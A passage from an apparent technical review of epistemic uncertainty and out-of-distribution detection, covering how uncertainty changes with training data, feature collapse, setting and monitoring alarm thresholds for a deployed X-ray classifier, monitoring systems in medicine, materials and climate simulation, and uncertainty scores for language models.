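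The claim by Li and colleagues can therefore be true of EU in classification, although their plot doesn't show it. For it to hold, the raw score must keep growing as inputs move away from the data, which is realistic for the most common networks. Kristiadi and colleagues cite a theorem that the confidence of these networks approaches 1 as an input is scaled up. They also prove that a normal distribution over the weights keeps the confidence below a limit. This limit gives less protection as data accumulate, because the variance of the weights shrinks. In the one-weight example, the formula puts the limit at 0.83 when the variance of w is 1, but at 0.9999999 when it is 0.01.

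### More data in a regression

For numerical predictions, more data need not change how inputs rank by epistemic uncertainty (EU). Suppose y = wx plus noise of variance 1, the training inputs have a mean square of 1, and the prior on w is flat. After n observations, the variance of w is about 1/n, so EU at x is about x²/n.

| n | EU at x = 1 | EU at x = 10 | TU at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
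| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

EU at x = 10 is always 100 times as large as at x = 1, so adding observations doesn't change an AUROC computed from EU, but it does make a fixed threshold fail. A threshold of 0.05 flags x = 10 after 100 observations and accepts it after 10,000, so the builder has to reset it whenever the model is retrained. TU works less well than EU, because ordinary differences in noise between inputs would hide the excess of 0.01 at x = 10.

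If the true relationship is a straight line, the fall in EU is also correct. After 10,000 observations, the model predicts well at x = 10, even though this input is still OOD and far from all the training inputs. If the relationship bends outside the training range, the low EU is wrong, because Q contains only straight lines. The fitted model gives the same EU in both cases.

CreWare, the credal method of Löhr and colleagues, compares inputs with the training data directly, but its results depend on n in the same way. Suppose that, for an unfamiliar input, each training example counts as 0.001 of an observation on average. With 100 examples, the evidence is 0.1 and the set runs from 0.10 to 0.90, as in the earlier example. With 10,000 examples and the same similarity measure, the evidence is 10 and the set runs only from 0.45 to 0.55.

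### A feature that was always zero

The collapse argument assumes that more data inform the model about everything. Add a second input feature to the regression, with its own coefficient, and suppose it was zero in every training example. The data contain no information about this coefficient, so its variance stays at the prior value τ², and

EU = x₁²/n + τ²x₂².

With τ² = 1, an input with x₂ = 3 has an epistemic uncertainty (EU) of at least 9, however large n becomes, because the exact posterior never collapses in the x₂ direction. EU therefore stays above any reasonable threshold for flagging the input.

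Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding result for neural networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If an input feature is zero throughout training and its weights are independent of the other weights under the prior, the posterior for those weights equals their prior. The paper's example is the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black.

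Ordinary training loses this uncertainty. The gradient of the loss for such a weight is zero, so only weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, changes it. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and 40,000 steps, the weight shrinks to about 14% of its random starting value, and the variance between ensemble members shrinks to about 2% of its starting value. A bright corner pixel then has little effect on the members' predictions, and the members agree. A Laplace approximation over all the weights would keep the uncertainty, because the loss on the training data doesn't change with such a weight, but an approximation restricted to the last layer would lose it.

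Preserving epistemic uncertainty can make a model less accurate on shifted data. Izmailov and colleagues describe a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but reached only 44% on heavily pixelated images, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. Their explanation is that corrupted images activate weights that the training data never constrained, and these random weights disturb the predictions. They propose a prior that gives such weights a low variance, which improved accuracy on shifted data. However, this prior should also reduce the disagreement among sampled networks that could have flagged those images. Accurate predictions and warnings about unfamiliar inputs may therefore require separate models.

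Exact inference doesn't guarantee high epistemic uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible, and found that common architectures imply priors over functions under which uncertainty doesn't follow the distribution of the training inputs. These failures come from the prior, so a better approximation of the posterior would reproduce them.

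### Features lost inside the network

The last layer of a deep network receives only the features that earlier layers have kept. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as the out-of-distribution class. Training never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis feature-distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, and a Bayesian last layer would do no better where the features coincide.

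To estimate how much information a network has lost, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its features, using ordinary and OOD examples. This "oracle" uses labels that no real detector has. Even for the largest network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They call the shortfall from 1 irreducible, but their test shows this only for linear detectors. A more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining inputs.

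A detector may also be unable to pick out the relevant features even when the network keeps them. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the few feature directions that best separated each OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 0.1 on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. As in the example with means of 2 and −2, choosing the right directions requires knowing the OOD source.

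Distance-aware networks try to prevent the loss itself. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, the 2021 paper that introduced DDU, uses the term "feature collapse" for when a network maps OOD inputs to regions of feature space occupied by ordinary inputs. The usual remedy limits how far the network can shrink or stretch distances. Suppose a layer computes x + g(x), and g multiplies distances by at most 0.5. The distance between two outputs is then between 0.5 and 1.5 times the distance between the inputs, so different inputs can't produce the same output. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g by rescaling its weights. In a toy problem in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), an unrestricted network was certain even far from the data, while a restricted one came close to the ideal.

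The guarantee is weaker for real image networks. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that networks with downsampling layers, which reduce an image's resolution, can't satisfy the lower limit. Most work in this area also found that a looser limit, with a factor above 1, gave better results. The paper concludes that the good performance of these networks needs another explanation.

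The distance that the network should preserve must also be fixed in advance, which is difficult for data such as images (*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2021). Spectral normalisation corresponds to ordinary Euclidean distance. Two photographs of cats against different backgrounds can be further apart in pixels than a cat and a dog on the same sofa. Preserving pixel distances would keep the dog's features distinct from the cat's, but wouldn't make the dog look more unusual than another cat. Gillis and Trappenberg rate distance-aware networks among the best single-pass detectors, but DDU's poor results on near ImageNet sets show that these networks don't perform well everywhere.

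### Larger training sets in practice

Experiments with full networks don't support a general rule that more training data makes epistemic uncertainty (EU) worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), an early example, found that EU fell as the training set grew but stayed considerably higher when the test data came from a different dataset. It concluded that more data can explain away EU on familiar inputs but not on OOD ones.

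In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied network size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten simple networks on CIFAR-10, and used images of house numbers as the OOD data. Detection by mutual information worked well for large networks with a lot of data, but was worse than chance for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data. More data improved detection for large networks and worsened it for small ones. With MNIST as the training data, average EU was higher on OOD inputs than on in-distribution inputs at every size.

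Their results also suggest that low EU is not reliable evidence of knowledge. In their ensemble of ten ResNet-18s, average EU on familiar images rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then began to fall. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), which measures errors against known true probabilities, reports a similar pattern. The epistemic part was artificially low for very small training sets because the networks were overconfident, rose between about 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and then fell steadily.

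The detector's performance depends on how fast EU falls on familiar inputs compared with unfamiliar ones as the training set grows. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that EU on both kinds of input often follows a power law in the training-set size N. Their OOD data were corrupted versions of the training classes. Suppose average EU falls as N^(−0.5) on familiar inputs and N^(−0.3) on OOD inputs. A hundredfold increase in data then multiplies the ratio of OOD to familiar EU by about 2.5. If the exponents were swapped, it would divide the ratio by the same factor. These averages alone don't determine the detector's AUROC. The researchers also found settings in which EU rose with more data, and concluded that EU typically remains non-negligible even on large datasets. The unlimited-data limit is therefore a poor guide to EU on real training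 sets.

### Telling the causes apart

The causes call for different remedies.

| Failure | Cause | Would a more accurate posterior help? |
|---|---|---|
| Every good car-truck boundary puts dogs with trucks | The question asked | No |
| EU at x = 10 falls as data accumulate, and the prediction there is good | The question asked | No |
| Dogs have the same features as cats | Lost features | Only if it also covers the layers that compute the features |
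| An ensemble ignores a pixel that was always black | Approximation of Q | Yes, but predictions may suffer |
| Exact inference gives low EU on OOD inputs | Prior, or too narrow a model class | No |

A builder with even a few hundred examples from a likely OOD source can train a linear classifier on the network's features, as Li and colleagues did, to test whether the network has lost the information that distinguishes them from in-distribution data. If the classifier separates held-out examples well, the features contain that information and the uncertainty score fails to use it. If the classifier fails, the builder should try a different or more broadly pretrained network before refining Q. Comparing a full ensemble with several last layers on shared features helps to identify whether the approximation is the cause, because the shared-feature method cannot express disagreement that appears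 only in the full ensemble.

Some apparent failures come from the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark whose OOD set included one of the training classes. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, since better benchmarks can remove such an error but not the mismatch between the two questions.

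Other researchers have accepted the criticism but kept EU as a score. Hofman and colleagues cite it in their 2025 paper on choosing a loss for each task, but still use OOD detection to compare measures of EU. This seems reasonable, because EU can help detect OOD inputs without directly measuring whether an input is OOD, provided the builder has checked that the two are correlated on data like those the system will receive.

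### The authors' advice

Li and colleagues advise builders to decide first whether they want to detect a shift or predict accurately despite it. For scans from another hospital or noisy photographs, a correct prediction is usually better than a warning. The two aims can conflict. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a set of OOD examples, improved detection of new classes in most of their tests but cut accuracy on shifted versions of the known classes by more than 10%.

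To detect OOD inputs, they consider an extra "anything else" class the most natural solution, but only if its training examples resemble the OOD inputs the model will receive. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes. Broad pretraining also helps but does not solve the problem. They recommend caution with ensembles and Bayesian methods, especially when in-distribution data are plentiful.

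In the long term, they recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is the right target, but by Bayes' rule it requires some assumption about p_out. For an X-ray classifier, the builder can name many likely sources, such as other body parts, other scanners and unlisted diseases, and collect examples of each. A detector trained on these examples estimates the intended probability for the named sources, and EU can serve as a second check for inputs from sources the builder did not name.

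## Running the detector on a deployed model

An epistemic uncertainty (EU) score only ranks inputs, but a deployed system has to act on each one as it arrives. For the chest X-ray classifier, this takes five steps:

1. Write down which inputs the model should handle, for example frontal chest X-rays of adults from two named types of scanner.
2. Record EU on normal inputs that the model did not see in training.
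3. Set the threshold from the number of false alarms that staff can review.
4. Decide what follows an alarm.
5. Log every alarm and review the log.

An image file often lists the body part and the scanner, so a simple rule in the first step can reject a knee X-ray without a second-order distribution. The detector then needs to compute EU only for inputs that pass such rules.

Held-out data matters in the second step because the networks tend to agree more on examples they trained on. A threshold based on training images would be too low and cause too many alarms. Someone should also look at the held-out images with the highest EU, since a few may be OOD images that nobody noticed.

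Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 X-rays a day and staff can review about 500 alarms. The threshold is the EU that 5% of the held-out images exceed. Because of sampling error, the true share of normal images above it may differ from 5%. With 1,000 held-out images, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points, so the builder should expect about 360 to 630 false alarms a day. With 10,000, the range is about 450 to 540.

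The team running the detector should agree in advance on what happens after an alarm, such as withholding the classifier's answer and sending the scan to a radiologist. The log should record the input, its epistemic uncertainty (EU), the model version and what the reviewer found. It should also include a random sample of inputs that raised no alarm, because the detector's misses cannot be found from the alarms alone.

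### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). The threshold flags 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs, giving 495 false alarms. If it also catches 40 of the 100 OOD inputs, there are 535 alarms, of which 7.5% are correct. Staff then review about 13 alarms for every OOD input they find, which is worthwhile only if missing one does more harm than spending staff time on 13 reviews.

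A catch rate of 40% is not pessimistic, because the single-network scores that Li and colleagues tested would have caught about 34 of the 100. Those scores accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average at the same false-alarm rate.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
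| 0.1% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 400 | 450 | 47% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 250 | 89% |

The last row matches the usual benchmark, which has equal numbers of normal and OOD images. Every row uses the same detector. An OOD input is eight times as likely as a normal one to raise an alarm (40% against 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds that the input is OOD by eight. For example, odds of 1 to 99 become about 8 to 99.

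AUROC doesn't reflect this, since it is also the same in every row. It doesn't determine the catch rate at a given threshold either. Suppose the scores of normal and OOD inputs each follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for the normal inputs and means set so that the AUROC is exactly 0.8. If the OOD scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 5% threshold catches 8 of the 100 OOD inputs. It catches 33 if their standard deviation is 1, and 55 if it is 2. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) makes the same point about approving production processes, where a good ranking does not guarantee good decisions at a fixed threshold. A builder should therefore ask for the catch rate at a false-alarm rate they can accept, and combine it with their own estimate of the base rate.

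The log can provide that estimate. In the example, 60 (0.6%) of the 9,465 inputs that raise no alarm are OOD. Reviewing 100 inputs without alarms each day would turn up about 19 OOD inputs in a month, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### One strange input or a drifting stream

Suppose a worn detector plate makes every X-ray slightly noisier and raises the average EU by 0.3 standard deviations. This shift is undetectable in a single image, because EU varies much more than that between images. But the average EU of 100 independent images has a standard error of only 0.1 standard deviations, so the shift amounts to three standard errors in a batch of 100.

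With 10,000 inputs a day, there are 100 such batches. Suppose an alarm goes off when a batch average is more than three standard errors above normal. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, stable data will cause a false alarm about once a week. After the shift, half the batches will exceed the limit, so staff will typically know within a few hundred images. The drift can also be seen in the daily number of single-image alarms. If the scores are normally distributed, the share above the old threshold rises from 5% to 8.9%, or from about 500 alarms a day to about 890.

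This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but successive images may come from the same patient, ward or technician. If any two images in a batch have a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the average rises from 0.1 to 0.24, and the shift is only 1.2 standard errors. Setting the limit from how much batch averages vary on ordinary days is safer than computing it from single images. The limit should also apply in both directions, because a fault that makes every image look alike may lower EU.

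Batch monitoring can't replace the alarm on single inputs, because one image with an EU ten standard deviations above normal moves the average EU of a 100-image batch by only one standard error.

EU can't detect drift that changes the correct labels but not the inputs. For example, a hospital might change its criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. A model that is no longer learning will output the same predictions for the same images, and therefore the same EU, so detecting the change requires new labels.

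Models that keep learning do respond, but not always helpfully. In Hofman and colleagues' simulated stream of loan applications, EU rose briefly after the abrupt change of inputs described earlier, but a gradual change left it largely unaffected, presumably because the random forest learned about the new inputs as they arrived. Hofman and colleagues also changed the rule that determines the labels. The forest couldn't fully relearn one new rule, and its uncertainty rose substantially, but with a simpler rule its EU fell to zero.

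*Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) reports that tracking uncertainty estimated from resampled training sets detected deteriorating models more accurately than classical statistical tests did. The experiments used only small and medium tabular datasets and no deep networks, so they provide limited support for monitoring an image classifier this way.

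### Which term for which action

Whether the model answers should depend on total uncertainty (TU), because an error does the same harm whether it comes from noise or from ignorance. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the better basis for raising an alarm or collecting data, since a noisy but familiar input calls for neither. The table assumes a loss of 0.3 for abstaining, as in the earlier example, and an EU threshold of 0.03, with uncertainty measured as variance.

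| Outputs of the four models | TU | EU | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | Abstain and raise an alarm |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.045 | Raise an alarm |

In the last row, the average probability is 0.87, so the expected loss of answering is 0.13 and the abstention rule allows the answer despite the alarm. But that expected loss is only as reliable as the average prediction, which the builder has checked on normal inputs. If the alarm is right and the input is OOD, the 0.13 is unreliable. Where errors are serious, an alarm should therefore also block the answer.

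Abstaining doesn't require an ensemble. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues rejected the images with the highest total uncertainty (TU) first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates.

| Method | Networks | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| Laplace approximation | 1 | 0.916 | 0.993 |
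| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 0.907 | 0.987 |
| Posterior network | 1 | 0.879 | 0.989 |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 0.930 | 0.997 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.935 | 0.997 |

Using ten networks raises the average accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points, though part of this gain probably comes from better predictions rather than better ranking. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation beat the ordinary network at OOD detection on ImageNet but do worse than it on this measure. A builder who needs both abstention and alarms may want a different score for each, since an improvement in one may not carry over to the other.

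The choice of measure for TU hardly mattered. For the deep ensemble on ImageNet, the average error rate on the kept images was 6.5% with squared error, 6.6% with log loss and 6.8% with zero-one loss. Zero-one loss, which matches this task, did worst here but best with the Laplace approximation.

The case for using EU to guide data collection is weaker in practice than in theory. In the benchmark described earlier, using TU to choose which examples to label worked at least as well as using EU. On the tabular data, the best results came from a single network trained with label smoothing, which replaces each training label with slightly less certain probabilities. That network provides no EU. A sensible compromise is to use a lasting rise in EU as the signal to collect data from a new source, and then to try TU for choosing individual examples.

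### Retraining and running costs

As in the earlier regression example, an old threshold can become too high after retraining, because EU usually falls as training data accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of EU is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on both normal and OOD inputs, and retraining halves every EU. At the old threshold, false alarms fall from 495 a day to about 96, and OOD inputs caught fall from 40 to 17. Staff would see far fewer alarms and might conclude that the new model is safer.

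The builder should therefore repeat the second and third steps each time they retrain the model, change the number of networks, or change how the system prepares images. This requires held-out data that never enters the training set. If staff add labelled alarms to the training data, the model should then handle those kinds of input, so the held-out set needs fresh examples of them too.

*AiiDA-TrainsPot* (2025) is a program for training models of the forces between atoms. After each round of training, it recalibrates the disagreement among its networks against structures with known answers, because the networks become more accurate with each round.

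How much hardware an ensemble needs depends on how quickly the system must respond. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per image, five networks run one after another take 100 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 X-rays a day need about 17 minutes of processor time, which is negligible for most hospitals. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds per frame, so the system would need to run the networks in parallel on several processors.

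If running all five networks on every input takes too much compute, one network can answer immediately and the others can run later on a sample of inputs. This is enough to detect drift, but it happens too late to stop bad answers. Another option is to run the other four networks only when the first is uncertain. If that happens for 10% of inputs, the average is 1.4 passes per input instead of 5. But the other networks then never run on inputs that the first misclassifies with confidence, which is where an ensemble is most needed.

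### A check on a brain-scan detector

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built an ensemble to monitor an FDA-cleared commercial product that finds bleeding in head CT scans. The product's maker doesn't disclose how it works, so the researchers could use only its yes/no answers. They trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 public scans and counted how many agreed with the product on each new scan.

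This count differs from EU as used so far because it reflects noise as well as ignorance. Five networks that each assign a scan a probability near 50% may still give different yes/no answers. That is acceptable here because we use the count to decide whether a radiologist should rely on the answer.

Fang and colleagues set the thresholds with radiologists, separately for each answer.

| Product's answer | More confidence | No change | Less confidence |
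|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 5 networks agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleeding | 5 networks agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

In the last column, the radiologist may ignore the product and read the scan in the usual way.

All five networks agreed with the product on 1,617 of the 2,919 scans from the researchers' own hospital. The product was wrong on 138 of these, nearly a quarter of its 592 errors, though Fang and colleagues describe the 138 as a small percentage of all cases. The published counts match the dataset's 1,315 scans with bleeding only if they are grouped by the product's answer. Grouped that way, the counts show that the product and all five networks missed bleeding in 117 of the 138 scans.

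Fang and colleagues also resampled the scans to imitate wards where bleeding is more or less common. When the product reported bleeding, checking the low-confidence cases raised accuracy by 4.7% in relative terms if 30% of patients had bleeding, and by 38% if 5% did, with unnecessary reviews in less than 1% of cases. When it reported no bleeding, checking raised accuracy by 3.4% if 30% of patients had bleeding, with unnecessary reviews in 1.1% of cases, and by 0.41% if 5% did, with unnecessary reviews in 1.4%. If the 0.41% and 1.4% refer to the same scans, there were about 3.5 unnecessary reviews for every corrected error.

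These results are retrospective. No radiologist used the system while reading the scans, and the calculation assumes that radiologists always correct the errors they review. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the level of agreement over days or months to detect drift, but they did not test this.

### Alarms inside simulations

Simulations of materials offer better evidence from actual use, because a program can respond to an alarm immediately. These simulations need the forces on each atom at every step. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, calculates the forces accurately but slowly, so a trained model usually predicts them instead. When the model's uncertainty on an arrangement of atoms exceeds a threshold, the program can run DFT on that arrangement, add the result to the training data and continue.

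*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, reports a simulation of 128 lithium atoms at the melting temperature that covered half a microsecond without failure and needed only about 50 additional DFT calculations. The score measured how far an arrangement of atoms lay outside the training data and did not require an ensemble. The review also describes FLARE, a Bayesian model whose epistemic and noise uncertainties both trigger new calculations.

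A detector can also use more than one threshold. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes a scheme that stores moderately uncertain arrangements for later calculation and stops the simulation when uncertainty is high. *AiiDA-TrainsPot* selects up to 1,000 new structures per round by default and stops when no structure exceeds its disagreement threshold, or after a fixed number of rounds.

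These systems have two unusual advantages that a hospital using the same method would lack. The correct answer can always be calculated, and a false alarm wastes computing time but no one's attention.

*Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) uses a different fallback in a climate model. A neural network estimates the effect of rising air and thunderstorms, which are too small for the model's grid of roughly 160 kilometres, and also predicts its own error. Heuer and colleagues convert each predicted error to a percentile of the predicted errors on validation data. The simulation uses the network alone below the 20th percentile, only the conventional formula above the 60th, and a mix of the two in between, with equal weights at the 40th.

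On inputs like the validation data, these settings give the network an average weight of only 0.4. This alarm rate would be far too high in a hospital, but here a false alarm does little harm because the conventional formula runs at every step anyway. Because the thresholds are percentiles, they also mean the same thing for a retrained network that predicts errors on a different scale, provided someone recomputes the percentiles.

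Several of the mixed versions beat the conventional formula in year-long runs, for example on rainfall statistics. The simulations stayed stable for at least 20 years when noise was added to the inputs during training. The network on its own was also stable for that long with the same training, so the stability can't be attributed to the fallback.

The predicted error is high both where outcomes are noisy and where training examples are scarce, so it is not an estimate of EU either. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate novelty detector might be more reliable on OOD inputs. They also point out that the weight given to the network may fall during a simulation of a warming climate. The errors would then gradually shift from the network's to the conventional formula's, which could be mistaken for a change in the climate. Their proof of concept ran inside a full climate model but not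 in an operational forecast.

### Language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a first-order prediction can be defined over several kinds of outcome. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish scores based on tokens, sampled answers and meanings.

The model already outputs a probability for each possible next token, so a token-based score needs only one pass. However, the score penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.005. Averaging over the answer's length helps, but a token can still be uncertain just because there are many ways to phrase the same fact.

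Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a second model, trained to detect implication, predicts that each implies the other. Suppose ten sampled answers all have different wording, but eight name Paris and two name Lyon. Their entropy is 3.3 bits if each wording counts as a different answer, but only 0.72 bits when they are grouped by meaning.

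Samples from one model are draws from a first-order prediction, so semantic entropy measures TU. To get Q, we have to vary something besides the random choice of tokens, such as the model. Suppose two models each answer "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" half the time to one question. On another question, one model always answers "Paris" and the other always answers "Lyon". The pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit for both questions, but the mutual information is 0 for the first and 1 bit for the second. Inputs A and B differ in the same way, but less extremely.

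Training several large language models is rarely affordable, and it may not help much. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Kirsch in which epistemic uncertainty collapsed as models grew, because supposedly independent models came to make similar predictions. Agreement among such models is therefore poor evidence that their predictions are correct.

Varying the question takes less compute. The *probly* package includes input clarification, which rewrites an ambiguous question in several more specific ways and samples answers to each version. The spread between versions counts as aleatoric, because it comes from the question's ambiguity, and the entropy that remains within each version counts as epistemic. This reverses the roles of the two terms in an ensemble. The remaining entropy isn't always due to a lack of knowledge, because some requests, such as suggesting a name for a cat, have many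 good answers.

One can also prompt the model to state its confidence. This takes a single pass but yields one number rather than a second-order distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this number is less well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs and under adversarial prompts.

The number of samples limits what any sampling method can find. A meaning with a probability of 5% will be missing from a set of 20 samples 36% of the time, and from a set of 5 samples 77% of the time. Taking more samples also adds delay. In a speed test by Hofman and colleagues, a small model on one graphics card took about 66 seconds to generate 20 answers one at a time and about 10 seconds to generate them together. Grouping the answers took 0.11 seconds in the faster version. A ten-second delay is acceptable for a report that someone will read later, but not for a conversation.

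That test measured only speed. On accuracy, Gillis and Trappenberg cite work in which semantic entropy reliably detected hallucinations (fluent but false statements). They add that researchers have validated most such scores only by their correlation with errors, and that none of the common ones comes with a guarantee that still holds when the model, prompt or domain changes. Conformal methods, which here return sets of answers instead of sets of labels, come closest to such a guarantee but so far work only in narrow settings.

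The builder therefore has to set a language model's threshold using questions that resemble those in actual use and have checked answers, and has to reset it after rewording the prompt or changing the model. This is feasible for an assistant that answers questions about one company's insurance policies. For a general chatbot, the first step fails because nobody can say which questions it should not receive. If a model gives the same false answer in all 20 samples, its semantic entropy is zero, so no threshold will catch the error.
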